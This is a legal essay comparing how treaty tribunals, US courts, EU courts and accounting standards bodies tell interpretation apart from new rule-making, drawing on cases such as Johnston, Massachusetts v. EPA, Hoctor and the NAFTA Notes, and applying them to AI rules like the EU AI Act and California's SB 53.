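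China objected that the services agreement lets countries open their markets gradually, so a tribunal should not enlarge a commitment by giving its words a later meaning. The Appellate Body replied that gradual opening does not narrow the commitments a country has already made. China also argued that a tribunal should resolve doubt in favour of the state that bears the obligation. The Appellate Body did not decide whether WTO law includes that principle, because it found no doubt to resolve. An AI developer that asks a court to read its duties narrowly can expect a similar answer if the text and its context settle the question.

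### What makes a term generic

Gokhale (2025) objects that *US–Shrimp* gives no test for deciding when a term is generic. Without one, an interpreter could call almost any term generic and then claim that its meaning evolves.

In Nolte's comparison of the cases, courts have usually kept the original meaning of terms that fix a boundary, such as a "watershed", the "mouth" of a river or its "main channel". The terms they have allowed to evolve depend more on context, such as the "well-being and development" of a people. As part of a test, an interpreter can therefore ask what the parties would lose if the term's coverage changed. A new meaning for "main channel" would unsettle a border, and in a dispute between Botswana and Namibia it could have moved an island from one country to the other. A right to trade, however, still serves its purpose when new kinds of trade appear.

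A term's application can evolve even when the term is not generic. The *Iron Rhine* arbitration (2005) concerned Belgium's old treaty right to a railway across the Netherlands. The tribunal accepted that the dispute was about new railway technology rather than a generic term, but it still took the technology into account, largely to keep the arrangement workable.

Nolte concludes that evolutive interpretation is a result that the usual methods sometimes produce, not a separate method. The International Court of Justice has stayed close to the text when reaching such results. The WTO's tribunal has reached them only in exceptional cases, while the human rights court in Strasbourg reaches them regularly.

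### Rights that the drafters left out

The Strasbourg court calls the European Convention on Human Rights a "living instrument" that judges must read in the light of present-day conditions. Bošnjak's *Climate Change* opens with this formula. *Johnston v. Ireland* (1986) set a limit on such readings. Ireland's constitution then prohibited divorce, so Roy Johnston, who had separated from his wife and had a daughter with another woman, could not remarry. He argued that the Convention's right to marry must include a right to divorce.

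The judges refused, because the right to marry ordinarily covers forming a marriage, not ending one. The drafters had also based their text on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights but left out its mention of equal rights at a marriage's dissolution. The judges held that evolutive interpretation cannot create a right that was absent from the start, particularly if the drafters omitted it on purpose. But in the same judgment, they found that Ireland's treatment of children born outside marriage breached the existing right to respect for family life.

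It can be hard to tell a new right from a new application of an old one. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland* (2024), an association of older women complained that Switzerland was exposing them to dangerous heat by doing too little about climate change. The majority held that the right to respect for private and family life includes protection from serious effects of climate change on people's health and quality of life. As a result, states must adopt and apply measures capable of mitigating climate change, and substantially reduce their emissions with a view to reaching net neutrality within, in principle, three decades (quoted in Strasbourg Observers, 2024).

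The majority built on earlier cases in which the Court had applied this right to pollution from particular sources, such as a waste plant near a family's home. It accepted that the Convention contains no general right to a healthy environment, but thought the Court would risk obstructing reform if it stopped adapting the Convention. It answered the objection that voters should decide climate policy, saying that courts complement the democratic process by making governments obey the law. It also left states wide discretion over how to cut emissions.

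Judge Tim Eicke disagreed and quoted *Johnston*. He argued that the Convention states had deliberately left out an environmental right, since they had repeatedly declined to adopt a protocol that would have added one. He added that the Court had no authority to enforce climate treaties, and that in the Paris Agreement states had deliberately moved from binding targets to targets that each country sets for itself. He also doubted that judges could assess national climate policy, given that Switzerland's latest report under the UN climate convention ran to 297 pages and 21 experts had reviewed an earlier submission.

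Eicke's comparison with *Johnston* is open to question. The Convention's drafters had a text about dissolution and left it out, which is good evidence of what they adopted. A later refusal to add a protocol is weaker evidence, because a government might reject a broad new right while accepting that an existing one covers severe harm to health.

He has a stronger case against the detail of the duty. Even if the words "private and family life" cover harm from heat, they do not contain a timetable for reaching net neutrality. So an interpreter can be right that an old term covers a new harm and still go too far in saying what the rule requires.

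### Plain words with large consequences

American courts ask what a statute's plain words cover, and sometimes whether Congress would have left such a large decision to an agency. They seldom ask whether the statute's terms are generic.

The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set standards for any "air pollutant" from new vehicles that it judges to contribute to dangerous air pollution. The Act defines the term as any air pollution agent, "including" any physical or chemical substance that enters the outside air. The EPA denied that the Act gave it authority over greenhouse gases. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the definition covered them. The majority reasoned that Congress might not have foreseen global warming, but had chosen broad language so that scientific developments would not make the Act obsolete.

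Justice Scalia objected that even a Frisbee would be an air pollutant on this reading. He took the substances listed after "including" as examples of air pollution agents, so something would have to pollute the air to count. The ruling required the EPA to decide whether greenhouse gases endangered the public, or to give a reason based on the statute for not deciding, but it did not itself require the agency to regulate them.

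Seven years earlier the Court had refused to apply similarly broad words to tobacco. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and medical devices under a law that defines drugs to include articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". In 1996 the FDA concluded that nicotine was a drug and cigarettes were devices for delivering it. Cigarettes were not new, but the agency had new evidence about what their makers intended.

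The Court rejected this in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), again by five votes to four. The FDA had found cigarettes so dangerous that the law would have required it to ban them. But Congress had passed six statutes on tobacco and health since 1965, all of which assumed that cigarettes would stay on sale, and the FDA had long said that it had no authority over cigarettes. The majority did not believe that Congress had delegated such an important decision in so obscure a way. The *Massachusetts* majority said the tobacco case was different because regulating greenhouse gases would not lead to a ban and did not conflict with later statutes. Congress gave the FDA power over tobacco in 2009.

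*Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) applied plain words in a way that few people expected when Congress enacted them. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to dismiss someone "because of" that person's sex. A Georgia county dismissed Gerald Bostock after he joined a gay softball league. Justice Gorsuch, writing for a majority of six, assumed that "sex" meant biological sex in 1964. He then imagined a man and a woman who work for the same employer and are both attracted to men. If the employer dismisses only the man for that attraction, his sex is one of the reasons. The majority relied on the meaning the words had in 1964, so the unexpected result came from how the words were applied and not from a change in their meaning.

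Congress had later failed to pass several bills that expressly mentioned sexual orientation, but the majority gave this little weight because legislators can reject a bill for many reasons. Eicke's argument about the missing protocol faces the same difficulty. Justice Kavanaugh argued in dissent that the majority had combined the literal meanings of separate words, whereas ordinary speakers distinguish discrimination by sex from discrimination by sexual orientation. The Court left questions about bathrooms, locker rooms and dress codes for other cases.

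In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Court was far less willing to apply broad words to everything they could cover. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to base limits for existing power stations on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency had usually chosen measures that made individual plants cleaner. In 2015 it instead assumed that operators would move production from coal to gas and renewables, and set the limits accordingly. It projected that coal's share of American electricity would fall from 38% in 2014 to 27% by 2030.

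The majority accepted that such a shift could be called a "system". But it held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to use a power this large, particularly when the agency relies on a little-used provision and Congress has rejected similar schemes. Justice Kagan replied in dissent that Congress uses broad terms so that agencies can respond to large new problems.

The size of the consequences does not explain these decisions on its own. Greenhouse gases come from nearly every car in the country, and *Bostock* protected millions of employees. But in both cases the rule applied in the same way as before, to more substances or more people. In the tobacco and power-station cases, the agency would have gained a new kind of power, to ban a product that Congress had left on sale or to change how a country generates electricity. This distinction is useful but imprecise, because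 a judge who dislikes a regulation can usually find a way to call the power behind it new.

### A number that the agency could not change

After *Massachusetts*, the EPA concluded that greenhouse gases also counted under the Clean Air Act's permit programmes for factories, power stations and other fixed sources. A source needed an operating permit if it could emit 100 tons a year of "any air pollutant". The threshold for permits to build or modify a facility was 100 or 250 tons, depending on its type. These amounts suit pollutants such as sulphur dioxide, but carbon dioxide comes out in far larger quantities. Even large hotels and shops could exceed the thresholds. The EPA estimated the effect of applying them to greenhouse gases:

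| | Existing programme | With greenhouse gases |
|---|---|---|
| Construction permit applications a year | About 800 | Nearly 82,000 |
| Annual cost of running the construction programme | $12 million | Over $1.5 billion |
| Sources needing operating permits | Fewer than 15,000 | About 6.1 million |
| Annual cost of running the operating programme | $62 million | $21 billion |

The EPA therefore set its own threshold for greenhouse gases, generally 100,000 tons a year, measured by their warming effect. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the agency had no power to do this. An agency can choose among reasonable readings of an unclear term, but it cannot replace a clear number it finds inconvenient with one 400 or 1,000 times higher. The Court took the absurd results as a sign that the EPA had misread "any air pollutant", which in these programmes did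 not have to include greenhouse gases.

The EPA lost little in practice, because the Court let it require greenhouse-gas controls at sources that already needed construction permits for other pollutants. Those sources produced about 83% of greenhouse-gas emissions from fixed sources, while the additional sources the EPA wanted to cover produced about 3%. Justice Breyer, who dissented in part, would have kept greenhouse gases within "any air pollutant" and read an unwritten exception for small emitters into "any source". The Court and Breyer both kept the number in the statute and narrowed one of the general phrases around it.

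### Applying the cases to AI rules

A definition based on capabilities, like the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, resembles "comercio" more than a boundary. It names a class by what its members can do, and the Act has no end date. The lack of an end date adds little to the comparison, because most legislation stays in force until someone repeals it. Duration would matter more for a company's promise about a single product release, which gives little reason to presume that its terms evolve.

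The Court of Justice of the EU also held in *CILFIT* (1982) that interpreters must consider the state of EU law at the time they apply a provision. Interpreters do not need the presumption from the river case for "high-impact capabilities", because the term's coverage expressly changes over time.

The definition must still exclude something. A regulator might argue that any model is general-purpose because somebody could build tools around it that serve many ends. "General-purpose" would then exclude as little as "commerce" would have on Costa Rica's reading. If a new kind of model meets the definition, its provider owes only the duties in the Act. A regulator that derived a licensing scheme from a duty to reduce risks would be open to Eicke's objection about the timetable for net neutrality.

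Omissions need more care. The AI Act's exclusion of models used for research before they reach the market is part of the text, so an interpreter cannot dismiss it as an oversight. If the drafting records showed that the legislature had removed a clause covering some class of models, a developer could rely on *Johnston*. A later failure to amend the Act would be weaker evidence. Compute thresholds need the same care. An interpreter would extend California's SB 53 if they counted the operations a finished model uses to answer questions as part of its training total.

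A new class of models can be economically important and still fall within a capability definition. *Massachusetts* and *Bostock* support applying the same duties to more things if the words cover them. A regulator should look for clearer authority if its reading would give it a new kind of power, such as control over which data centres a company may build. EU courts have no doctrine quite like the one in *West Virginia*, but the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of any policy area for the legislature.

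A compute threshold is closer to the tonnage limits. The figure of 10^25 operations stays the same even if better methods make a model trained with a tenth as much compute equally dangerous, or if cheaper chips bring many modest models above it, however expensive enforcement becomes. Unlike the EPA, the Commission has express powers to amend the figure and to set its presumption aside for a particular model. A court that thought SB 53's figure outdated would still have to apply it until the law was amended.

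A regulator that cannot change the number can still be tempted to reinterpret the words around it, as both sides did in the permit case. For distilled models, either counting or excluding the larger model's operations may be a fair reading of "training", but the regulator should apply the same reading to models it wants to cover and models it would rather leave out.

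## When an official interpretation counts as a new rule

When a rule's wording allows several readings, an official can choose a sensible one and still lack the power to impose it. A court may strike down that reading because the wrong body adopted it or the right body skipped a required procedure, even if the court doesn't think it a bad reading. The same content can later become law if the right body adopts it properly.

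Officials are often tempted to interpret a rule when they should make a new one, because interpreting is much quicker. An interpretation may need only a meeting or a signature, while amending a treaty may require the approval of several parliaments, and an American regulation can take years of public consultation.

### Treaty parties who interpret their own text

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) treats interpretation and amendment separately. Article 31(3) requires interpreters to take into account any later agreement between the parties about what their treaty means, and any later practice that establishes such an agreement. Article 39 lets the parties amend a treaty by agreement. Under Article 40, every party to a multilateral treaty must be notified of a proposed amendment and may help negotiate it, and the amendment binds only the parties that join it. Article 41 lets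 some of the parties change the treaty among themselves if the treaty does not forbid it and the change harms neither the other parties' rights nor the treaty's purpose.

Governments do not always make clear whether they are interpreting a treaty or amending it. In 2018 the International Law Commission (2022), a UN body of legal experts, adopted conclusions on such cases. Under Conclusion 7, parties who agree on how to read or apply their treaty are presumed to intend to interpret it, not amend it. Their agreement may widen or narrow the range of possible readings. The conclusion adds that states have not generally recognised a power to amend a treaty through practice alone. The conference that drafted the Vienna Convention had rejected an article that would have granted that power.

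The presumption makes sense for treaty parties because they have the power both to interpret the treaty and to amend it. If all of them sign an "interpretation" that changes the text, they could have made the same change openly, although they may have avoided a vote in their parliaments. A regulator that does the same has no power to amend the text, so it has a weaker claim to the benefit of the doubt.

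Article IX:2 of the agreement that set up the WTO lets three-fourths of the members adopt a binding interpretation, but not in a way that would undermine the amendment procedure. An amendment that alters members' rights and obligations generally binds only those that accept it, while an interpretation binds everyone, so without this limit a majority could impose new duties on the rest. Kaufmann-Kohler (2011), in *Interpretive Powers of the NAFTA Free Trade Commission*, reports the Appellate Body's view that such interpretations can clarify existing obligations but cannot add to or reduce them. WTO members had never used the power when she wrote, perhaps because there are so many of them, while the board of the International Monetary Fund had used a similar one ten times.

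WTO members have sometimes agreed on a meaning less formally. One WTO agreement requires countries to leave a "reasonable interval" between publishing a technical regulation and applying it, and in 2001 trade ministers declared that this normally meant at least six months. In *US–Clove Cigarettes* (2012), the Appellate Body held that the declaration was not a formal interpretation, because the ministers had acted without the recommendation that Article IX:2 requires, but that it was a later agreement under Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention. The United States had allowed three months before banning clove cigarettes. The word "normally" would have let it justify a shorter period, but it had not done so, and it lost on this point.

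### The NAFTA notes

The best-known dispute about a disguised treaty amendment arose under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which let foreign investors take Canada, Mexico and the United States to arbitration. Article 1105 required these countries to give investors treatment "in accordance with international law, including fair and equitable treatment". In April 2001 a tribunal held that Canada had breached this requirement in its treatment of Pope & Talbot, an American timber company. The tribunal read "fair and equitable treatment" as requiring more than international law already did.

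Three months later, while the tribunal was still working out the damages, NAFTA's Free Trade Commission issued Notes of Interpretation. The Commission consisted of cabinet-level representatives of the three governments, including Canada's. It declared that Article 1105 required only the minimum standard of customary international law, the part of international law that comes from the consistent practice of states. It also declared that "fair and equitable treatment" added nothing to that standard.

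Whether the Commission's statement was an interpretation or an amendment mattered because NAFTA made the Commission's interpretations binding on tribunals, while an amendment needed approval under each country's own procedures. Pope & Talbot argued that the Commission had amended the article by inserting the word "customary". Canada replied that a tribunal had no power to question anything the Commission called an interpretation.

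The NAFTA tribunal in *Pope & Talbot Inc. v. Government of Canada* (2002) rejected Canada's reply. Deciding the case under NAFTA required it to check whether NAFTA gave the Commission the power it had used. The tribunal observed that custom is only one of several sources of international law. It also asked for the drafting history. Canada had said it could find none, but eventually produced about 1,500 pages, including more than forty drafts, none of which had "customary" before "international law".

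The tribunal wrote that it would call the Notes an amendment if it had to choose. It did not have to choose, because Canadian officials had behaved badly enough to meet even the strict test for a breach that Canada proposed. They had answered the company's claim with threats, burdensome demands for documents and misleading memoranda to their minister. The tribunal therefore treated the Notes as a binding interpretation and still awarded damages.

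Its evidence for an amendment was less conclusive than it looks. Negotiators may leave out a word because they take it for granted, and Article 1105 carried the heading "minimum standard of treatment", a familiar phrase from customary law. The number of drafts without the word does not show whether the negotiators rejected it or assumed it.

Later tribunals mostly accepted the Notes. The *Mondev* tribunal (2002) readily called them an interpretation but, as Kaufmann-Kohler points out, did not explain why. In *ADF Group v. United States* (2003), another NAFTA tribunal refused to consider whether they were an amendment. It reasoned that all the parties were speaking through the Commission, and that nobody could know better what they had meant. It also reasoned that if tribunals could relabel an interpretation as an amendment, its binding force would soon disappear. It added that the parties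 needed a way to correct mistakes, since a series of separate tribunals was unlikely to keep the law consistent. The *Merrill & Ring* tribunal (2010) found the Notes closer to an amendment but drew no consequence from this.

The Government of Canada told a later tribunal that many of the opinions in the *Pope & Talbot* award were unnecessary to its decision, and that the award bound nobody outside that case. Brower takes the other side in *Why the FTC Notes of Interpretation Constitute a Partial Amendment of NAFTA*, and complains that few people in either camp had supported their view with detailed analysis. In practice, tribunals softened the Notes by how they interpreted them. Most held that customary law had developed since the 1920s, when a leading case required outrageous conduct for a state to be at fault.

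The argument in *ADF* is persuasive when everyone who made a rule agrees on its meaning, although it leaves largely open whether the interpretation is fair to an investor whose opponent helped to write it. The argument does not support interpretations by an agency that enforces a law made by others. When the European Commission interprets the AI Act, it does not speak for the Parliament and the Council, which adopted the Act.

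### Why American agencies may interpret without consultation

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act requires federal agencies to publish a proposed rule, invite written comments and explain their final decision. A rule that an agency adopts in this way, under a power from Congress, is a "legislative rule" and binds people much as a statute does. The Act exempts "interpretive rules", in which an agency says what it thinks existing law means, from this procedure. According to Levin's *Rulemaking and the guidance exemption*, this exemption and a similar one for policy statements may be the most frequently litigated issue of rulemaking procedure in the federal courts.

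The Seventh Circuit's *Hoctor v. United States Department of Agriculture* (1996) explains the reasons for the exemption. An agency has to interpret an unclear law to enforce it, and it would hardly enforce anything if each case that relied on a new theory first required a consultation that could take years. Interpretation also needs less fact-finding than policy-making, and an agency already knows its field. If the agency announces its interpretation before enforcing it, the people it regulates benefit from the warning.

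These reasons apply only while the agency confines itself to interpreting. The Congressional Research Service's *General Policy Statements* (2016) records the complaint that agencies use guidance to effectively change the law. Anthony argued in a well-known article, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, Guidances, Manuals, and the Like* (1992), that an agency should not use such documents to bind the public unless they really interpret existing law.

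*American Mining Congress v. Mine Safety & Health Administration* (1993) offers the best-known way to check. Mine operators had to report occupational illnesses under regulations that the agency had adopted after consultation, as Quimbee's *American Mining Congress v. Mine Safety and Health Administration* explains. The agency then sent out policy letters stating which chest X-ray readings counted as a "diagnosis" of lung disease that an operator had to report. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many cases against agencies, asked four questions about the letters:

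1. Without them, would the agency lack an adequate legal basis for enforcing the duty?
2. Had the agency published them in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of binding rules?
3. Had it expressly invoked its general power to make law?
4. Did they effectively amend an earlier legislative rule?

The court answered "no" to each question, though a single "yes" would have made the letters legislative. The regulations created the duty to report, and the letters only specified when it arose. On the last question, the court held that supplying more detail does not amend a rule, because otherwise an agency could only repeat the original words or replace them with equally vague ones.

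The answers to the second and third questions depend on choices the agency makes, and in 1994 the same court said that publication in the Code was only slight evidence. The first question is harder to manipulate. For AI rules, it is whether a regulator that withdrew its guideline could still penalise a developer for the same conduct under the law alone.

### The eight-foot fence

Patrick Hoctor kept lions, tigers and other large cats on a farm in Indiana. The animals lived in pens inside a fenced area, and Hoctor built another fence around the whole compound, making it six feet high at a government veterinarian's suggestion. The next year, an internal Department of Agriculture memorandum told inspectors that dangerous animals needed an outer fence at least eight feet high. The Department later penalised Hoctor, although it had never consulted the public about the eight-foot requirement.

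The Department had two possible sources for the eight-foot rule. The first was the Animal Welfare Act, which required it to set minimum standards for housing animals. The Seventh Circuit was willing to assume that this power extended to fences. But the Act left the Department to create any duties about fences, so there were none in the Act to interpret, and a new standard under it would be legislation.

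The Department relied on its own regulation, which required animal housing to be structurally sound and strong enough to contain the animals. The judges doubted that a rule about strength also governed height. The Department's lawyer answered that a six-foot fence has no structural strength between six and eight feet. The court found this argument ingenious but unpersuasive.

It then assumed, for argument's sake, that the regulation did impose a general duty to contain animals securely. An eight-foot fence would be consistent with that duty, but to interpret the regulation, the Department had to derive its rule from the text by reasoning, and no reasoning leads from "secure" to eight feet instead of seven and a half, nine or ten. The memorandum also required three feet between the fence and any pen, and that number could not be derived from the text either. Similarly, judges do not invent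 time limits for lawsuits, because they cannot reason from the idea of a wrongful injury to a deadline of two years or three.

Someone still has to choose a number, and the court held that an agency that does so is legislating and must first hear from the people who will bear the cost. Some of the thousands of animal dealers might have had to replace good fences with taller ones. Their objections could have led the Department to change the required height without harming the regulation's purpose. Because the Department had not consulted them, the court set aside the penalty.

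Interpretive rules can still contain numbers under the ruling. The mine-safety agency, for example, had taken its X-ray readings from established medical criteria. A number can also serve as a rule of thumb. The Department would have had a stronger case if it had presumed that a lower fence was insecure and let dealers prove otherwise. Its lawyer hinted at the hearing that a moat or an electrified fence might have been enough, but a lawyer cannot rewrite an agency's rule in court.

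Hoctor's case adds a condition to the idea that an interpreter may make a vague term more precise. The eight-foot figure settled what "secure" meant in borderline cases, and nobody showed that it was a bad figure. It still needed a legislative procedure because it was a free choice that allowed no exceptions. Suppose a law requires AI developers to test their models adequately before release. A regulator that reads this as "at least 30 days of outside testing" has made the same kind of rule as the eight-foot requirement. If it instead presumes that shorter testing is inadequate but accepts evidence to the contrary, the case still depends on whether the testing was adequate. The 10^23 figure in the Commission's AI guidelines is a rebuttable presumption of this kind.

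Whether an interpretation is "derivable" is a matter of degree. Most interpretations choose among several defensible readings, and in hard cases reasoning alone rarely leads to a single answer. The test works best at the extremes, where the agency either explains what a word means or picks a number that could easily have been different.

### Changed interpretations and judicial deference

An agency may also change its interpretation. In 2006 the US Department of Labor concluded that employers did not have to pay overtime to typical mortgage-loan officers. In 2010 it reversed this without public notice and comment. The D.C. Circuit held that an agency needed notice and comment to change a settled interpretation of its own regulation. The Supreme Court rejected this in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), reasoning that because the agency did not need notice and comment to issue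 its first interpretation, it did not need it to replace that interpretation.

This might alarm a company that had planned around the first reading. The Court answered that an interpretive rule lacks the force of law, so the company could still ask a judge to reject the new reading. Justice Scalia agreed with the result but thought this answer incomplete. Courts at that time generally accepted an agency's interpretation of its own unclear regulation unless it was plainly wrong. An agency could therefore write a vague regulation after consultation, fill in the details without further consultation, and expect judges to enforce them. The majority replied that courts still made the final decision about what a regulation meant.

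*Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) kept this deference but attached conditions. The judge must first use all the ordinary tools of interpretation and find that the regulation is genuinely ambiguous. The agency's reading must be reasonable, represent its official position and draw on its expertise. It must also reflect the agency's considered judgment, which excludes a reading that a lawyer devised for the lawsuit or one that takes people by surprise.

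*Kisor* concerned regulations that agencies write themselves. For statutes, courts had followed *Chevron* (1984) and accepted any reasonable agency reading of an ambiguous provision. The D.C. Circuit (2026) describes how this worked in a dispute over the word "mine" in the federal mine-safety law. In 2023, the court found the word ambiguous but rejected the Secretary of Labor's reading because she had not addressed several clues in the text. It sent the case back for her to interpret the word again.

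*Loper Bright* (2024) ended that arrangement. Judges may still find the agency's view persuasive, particularly if it has held that view consistently since Congress passed the law. Congress can also give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to define a term or to require what is "appropriate". The court then decides how far the discretion extends and whether the agency used it rationally. The ruling does not govern California's courts when they interpret SB 53.

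Neither case changed the exemption for interpretive rules, so an agency can still publish its reading without consulting anyone. But both cases made the exemption less useful, because the agency can now be less sure that judges will adopt that reading.

### Clarifications that added duties in the EU

EU courts first ask whether the Commission had the power to impose a duty at all, because each EU institution may act only within the powers the treaties give it. They also consider whether a document was meant to have legal effects, whatever its title.

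*France v. Commission* (C-303/90, 1991) concerned EU money for poorer regions. An EU regulation required member states to prevent fraud and other irregularities in spending this money, and to keep the Commission informed. The Commission then published a "code of conduct" setting out what member states should report and when. It said the code only spelled out what the regulation already required. The Court of Justice compared the two texts and found that the code imposed specific obligations that the regulation did not contain. It annulled the code because the Commission had no power to impose them.

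The second *France v. Commission* (C-57/95, 1997) is closer to a silent extension. The Commission withdrew a proposed directive on pension funds after the member states failed to agree on it. It then issued a "communication" on the same subject, which it presented as an explanation of the treaty's existing freedoms to provide services and move capital. In it, the Commission told governments, in mandatory language, which restrictions they could not place on pension funds' investments. The Court annulled the communication because it added obligations to those in the treaty. The Commission could still explain existing law after withdrawing the directive, but it could not use an explanation to impose duties that the legislature had failed to adopt.

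In both cases, the Court asked whether the Commission's text added anything to existing law. If it had not, France would have had no legal act to challenge. The Court found that it did, which also meant that the Commission had exceeded its powers. This resembles the first question in *American Mining Congress*, since both courts ask whether the duty would exist without the document.

Mandatory language helped France's case, but a more carefully worded document is harder to challenge. In 2014 the Commission recommended that member states protect people who gamble online, for example by limiting advertising. Belgium asked the EU courts to annul the recommendation, arguing that the Commission had no power to harmonise gambling law in this way. In *Belgium v. Commission* (C-16/16 P, 2018), the Court of Justice held that Belgium could not bring the case, because the treaty excludes recommendations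 from annulment on the ground that they do not bind anyone. The Court allows an exception for a text that is a recommendation in name only, which it judges by the text's wording, content, purpose and context. The exception did not apply here because the recommendation mostly invited governments to act and stated that it did not affect their right to regulate gambling.

Advocate General Bobek, who advised the Court in that case, had warned that recommendations can influence governments and courts without binding them. If nobody can challenge such a text, an institution can exceed its powers by wording its rules as recommendations.

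The Court partly closed this gap in *Fédération bancaire française* (C-911/19, 2021), known as *FBF*. The European Banking Authority, an EU agency, had issued guidelines on how banks should design and monitor products for ordinary customers. France's banking regulator announced that it would follow them, and a federation of French banks challenged that announcement in a French court. The Court of Justice held that nobody could sue to annul the guidelines, because they were not binding, but that the French court could ask the Court of Justice whether they were valid.

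The Court compared the guidelines with the legislation that set out the agency's powers. It insisted on strict review, because an agency free to issue guidelines on anything would upset the division of powers between the EU's institutions. It upheld the guidelines as within the agency's powers, but its reasoning means that a court can find a non-binding text invalid if someone can bring the question before it.

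An AI developer may find that difficult. The French banks could sue a national regulator, but the Commission itself enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so a developer may have no national decision to challenge. It may have to wait for the Commission to take a decision against it, and then argue that the decision relies on a duty found only in the guidelines.

Guidelines can also protect companies. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about fines for price-fixing, the Court held that the Commission may not depart from its own published guidelines without reasons consistent with equal treatment. A developer could therefore rely on a lenient guideline. People who think it too lenient have little recourse, because they cannot ask a court to annul a non-binding text, and EU courts generally hear private challenges only from those whom an act concerns directly and individually.

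### What each system looks at

| | Treaties | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Supports a presumption of interpretation; decisive in *ADF* | Some evidence of intent, but not decisive | Does not protect a text that adds duties |
| Binding effect | Some treaties make official interpretations binding | An interpretive rule has no force of its own | Usually decides whether anyone can seek annulment |
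| New duty | *Pope & Talbot* compared the notes with the text and its drafts | Could the agency enforce the duty without the document? | Does the document add to the law it explains? |
| Derivability from the text | Seldom a separate question | Decisive in *Hoctor* | Part of the search for new duties |

The label "interpretation" deserves the most weight when the body that chose it also has the power to amend the rule. It deserves little weight when a regulator applies it to its own document, because the regulator benefits from avoiding the consultation that a new rule would require.

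Binding effect is a poor test on its own. If a court reviews only binding documents, a regulator can avoid review by calling its document non-binding, while companies follow it anyway for fear of the regulator. A court can prevent this by asking whether the document creates duties that the law would not impose without it. This works well for the code of conduct, with its specific reporting duties, but it is less decisive for the eight-foot fence, because the Department could say that the duty to contain animals already existed and that it had only filled in the detail. To show that the Department was free to choose a different height, a court has to ask whether eight feet can be derived from that duty.

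These tests can give different results. A guideline that names a compute threshold as one sign among several creates no independent duty, even if nobody could derive the exact figure from the law. If the guideline made the same figure a fixed condition of coverage, it would fail as an interpretation, even if the regulator worded it mildly.

### Whether strict review discourages useful guidance

Strict review could lead a regulator to stop publishing explanatory documents if it expects a lawsuit over each one. It would still have to interpret the law whenever it brought a case, so developers would learn its views from penalties instead of guidelines. The Seventh Circuit made this point in the same judgment that struck down the eight-foot rule. Losing these documents would be especially harmful to AI developers while there are few court decisions to guide them.

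The rulings against agencies still left them free to explain the law, as long as they didn't enforce an explanation as if it were the law. ACUS, a federal body that advises American agencies on procedure, describes how to do this in *Agency Guidance Through Interpretive Rules* (2019). It advises agencies never to penalise someone merely for departing from an interpretive rule, and to use words such as "must" only to describe an existing duty or to instruct their own staff. It also says an interpretive rule should tell readers how to ask the agency to change, withdraw or waive it.

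This need not paralyse an agency. ACUS accepts that managers may require junior staff to follow an interpretation, as long as someone more senior can reconsider it, and that an agency may quickly dismiss repetitive or frivolous objections. According to WashU Law's *Interpretive rules in practice*, which reports interviews with agency officials, some agencies require their staff to follow an interpretive rule while it is in force. None of the officials said they would refuse to hear an objection to one, though a company under investigation might describe the experience differently.

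ACUS warns that an internal appeal may cost too much to give people a fair chance to object. Many companies will comply instead, and the non-binding document will then work much like a rule. This is a reason to consult before publishing guidance with large effects, even if the law does not require it. But an agency with too few staff may leave a consultation draft unfinished for years while companies treat it as the official view. ACUS suggests that such a draft could state a date on which the agency will either adopt or withdraw it.

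Consultation matters most for people outside the industry. A developer that dislikes a strict interpretation can fight it when the regulator tries to enforce it, but people whom a dangerous model might harm have no such chance to challenge a lenient one. No developer will challenge it for them, since it frees developers from a duty. ACUS notes that people outside a regulated industry often have no meaningful chance to comment after an agency has adopted an interpretation. It also tells agencies to give higher priority to hearing alternatives to interpretations that make a regulatory scheme less strict in practice. A regulator should therefore ask for outside views before announcing that a safety rule does not cover a class of AI models.

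## How standards committees answer questions about new cases

The courts in the NAFTA and eight-foot-fence cases examined interpretations that people had already relied on. Committees that maintain technical standards try to catch problems earlier. Many are allowed to explain a standard but not rewrite it, so their procedures require them to check whether an answer adds anything to the text before they publish it.

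### From a question to an agenda decision

Companies in much of the world prepare their accounts under standards written by the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). A separate body, the IFRS Interpretations Committee, answers questions about how those standards apply. The IFRS Foundation's *Due Process Handbook* (2026) sets out the procedures both bodies follow.

Anyone with an interest in company accounts can submit a question. The committee often consults national standard-setters and others about it, and then decides whether the standards need to change. They do only if the matter meets four criteria:

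1. The situation is common, or soon will be, and companies account for it in different ways that materially affect people.
2. The existing standards do not give a company an adequate basis for working out the required accounting.
3. The committee or the IASB can resolve the matter efficiently within the existing standards and the concepts behind them.
4. The matter is narrow enough to deal with efficiently, but large enough to justify the cost of an amendment.

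A committee can interpret the standards when they provide an adequate basis for an answer, meaning that a company could work out the answer from the text. The committee can then explain how the standards apply, even if the result is awkward. Otherwise, part of any answer would have to come from outside the text, and the committee would be making a new rule.

When a matter meets all four criteria, the committee votes in public either to ask the IASB for a narrow amendment or to draft an "IFRIC Interpretation". Despite the name, this document contains new requirements and has its own effective date. The committee normally allows at least 90 days for public comment on a draft, and the IASB must then approve the final version by the same supermajority that a new standard requires.

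When the committee concludes that the standards do not need to change, it explains why in a draft "agenda decision" and normally takes comments for 60 days. It can then confirm the decision, revise it or reconsider whether to change the standards. An agenda decision cannot add or change requirements. IAS Plus' *IFRS Foundation publishes revised Due Process Handbook* (2020) reports that the Foundation gave the IASB a vote on these decisions in 2020. Its members now say whether they object to the conclusion that the standards need no change or that the decision adds nothing to them, and four objections stop publication.

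The body with the authority to make new rules therefore confirms that the committee has not made one, and no outsider checks that confirmation. The Foundation's trustees hear complaints about procedure, but they may not treat a disputed accounting conclusion as a breach of procedure, and even a proven breach does not invalidate a published document.

### Is cryptocurrency cash?

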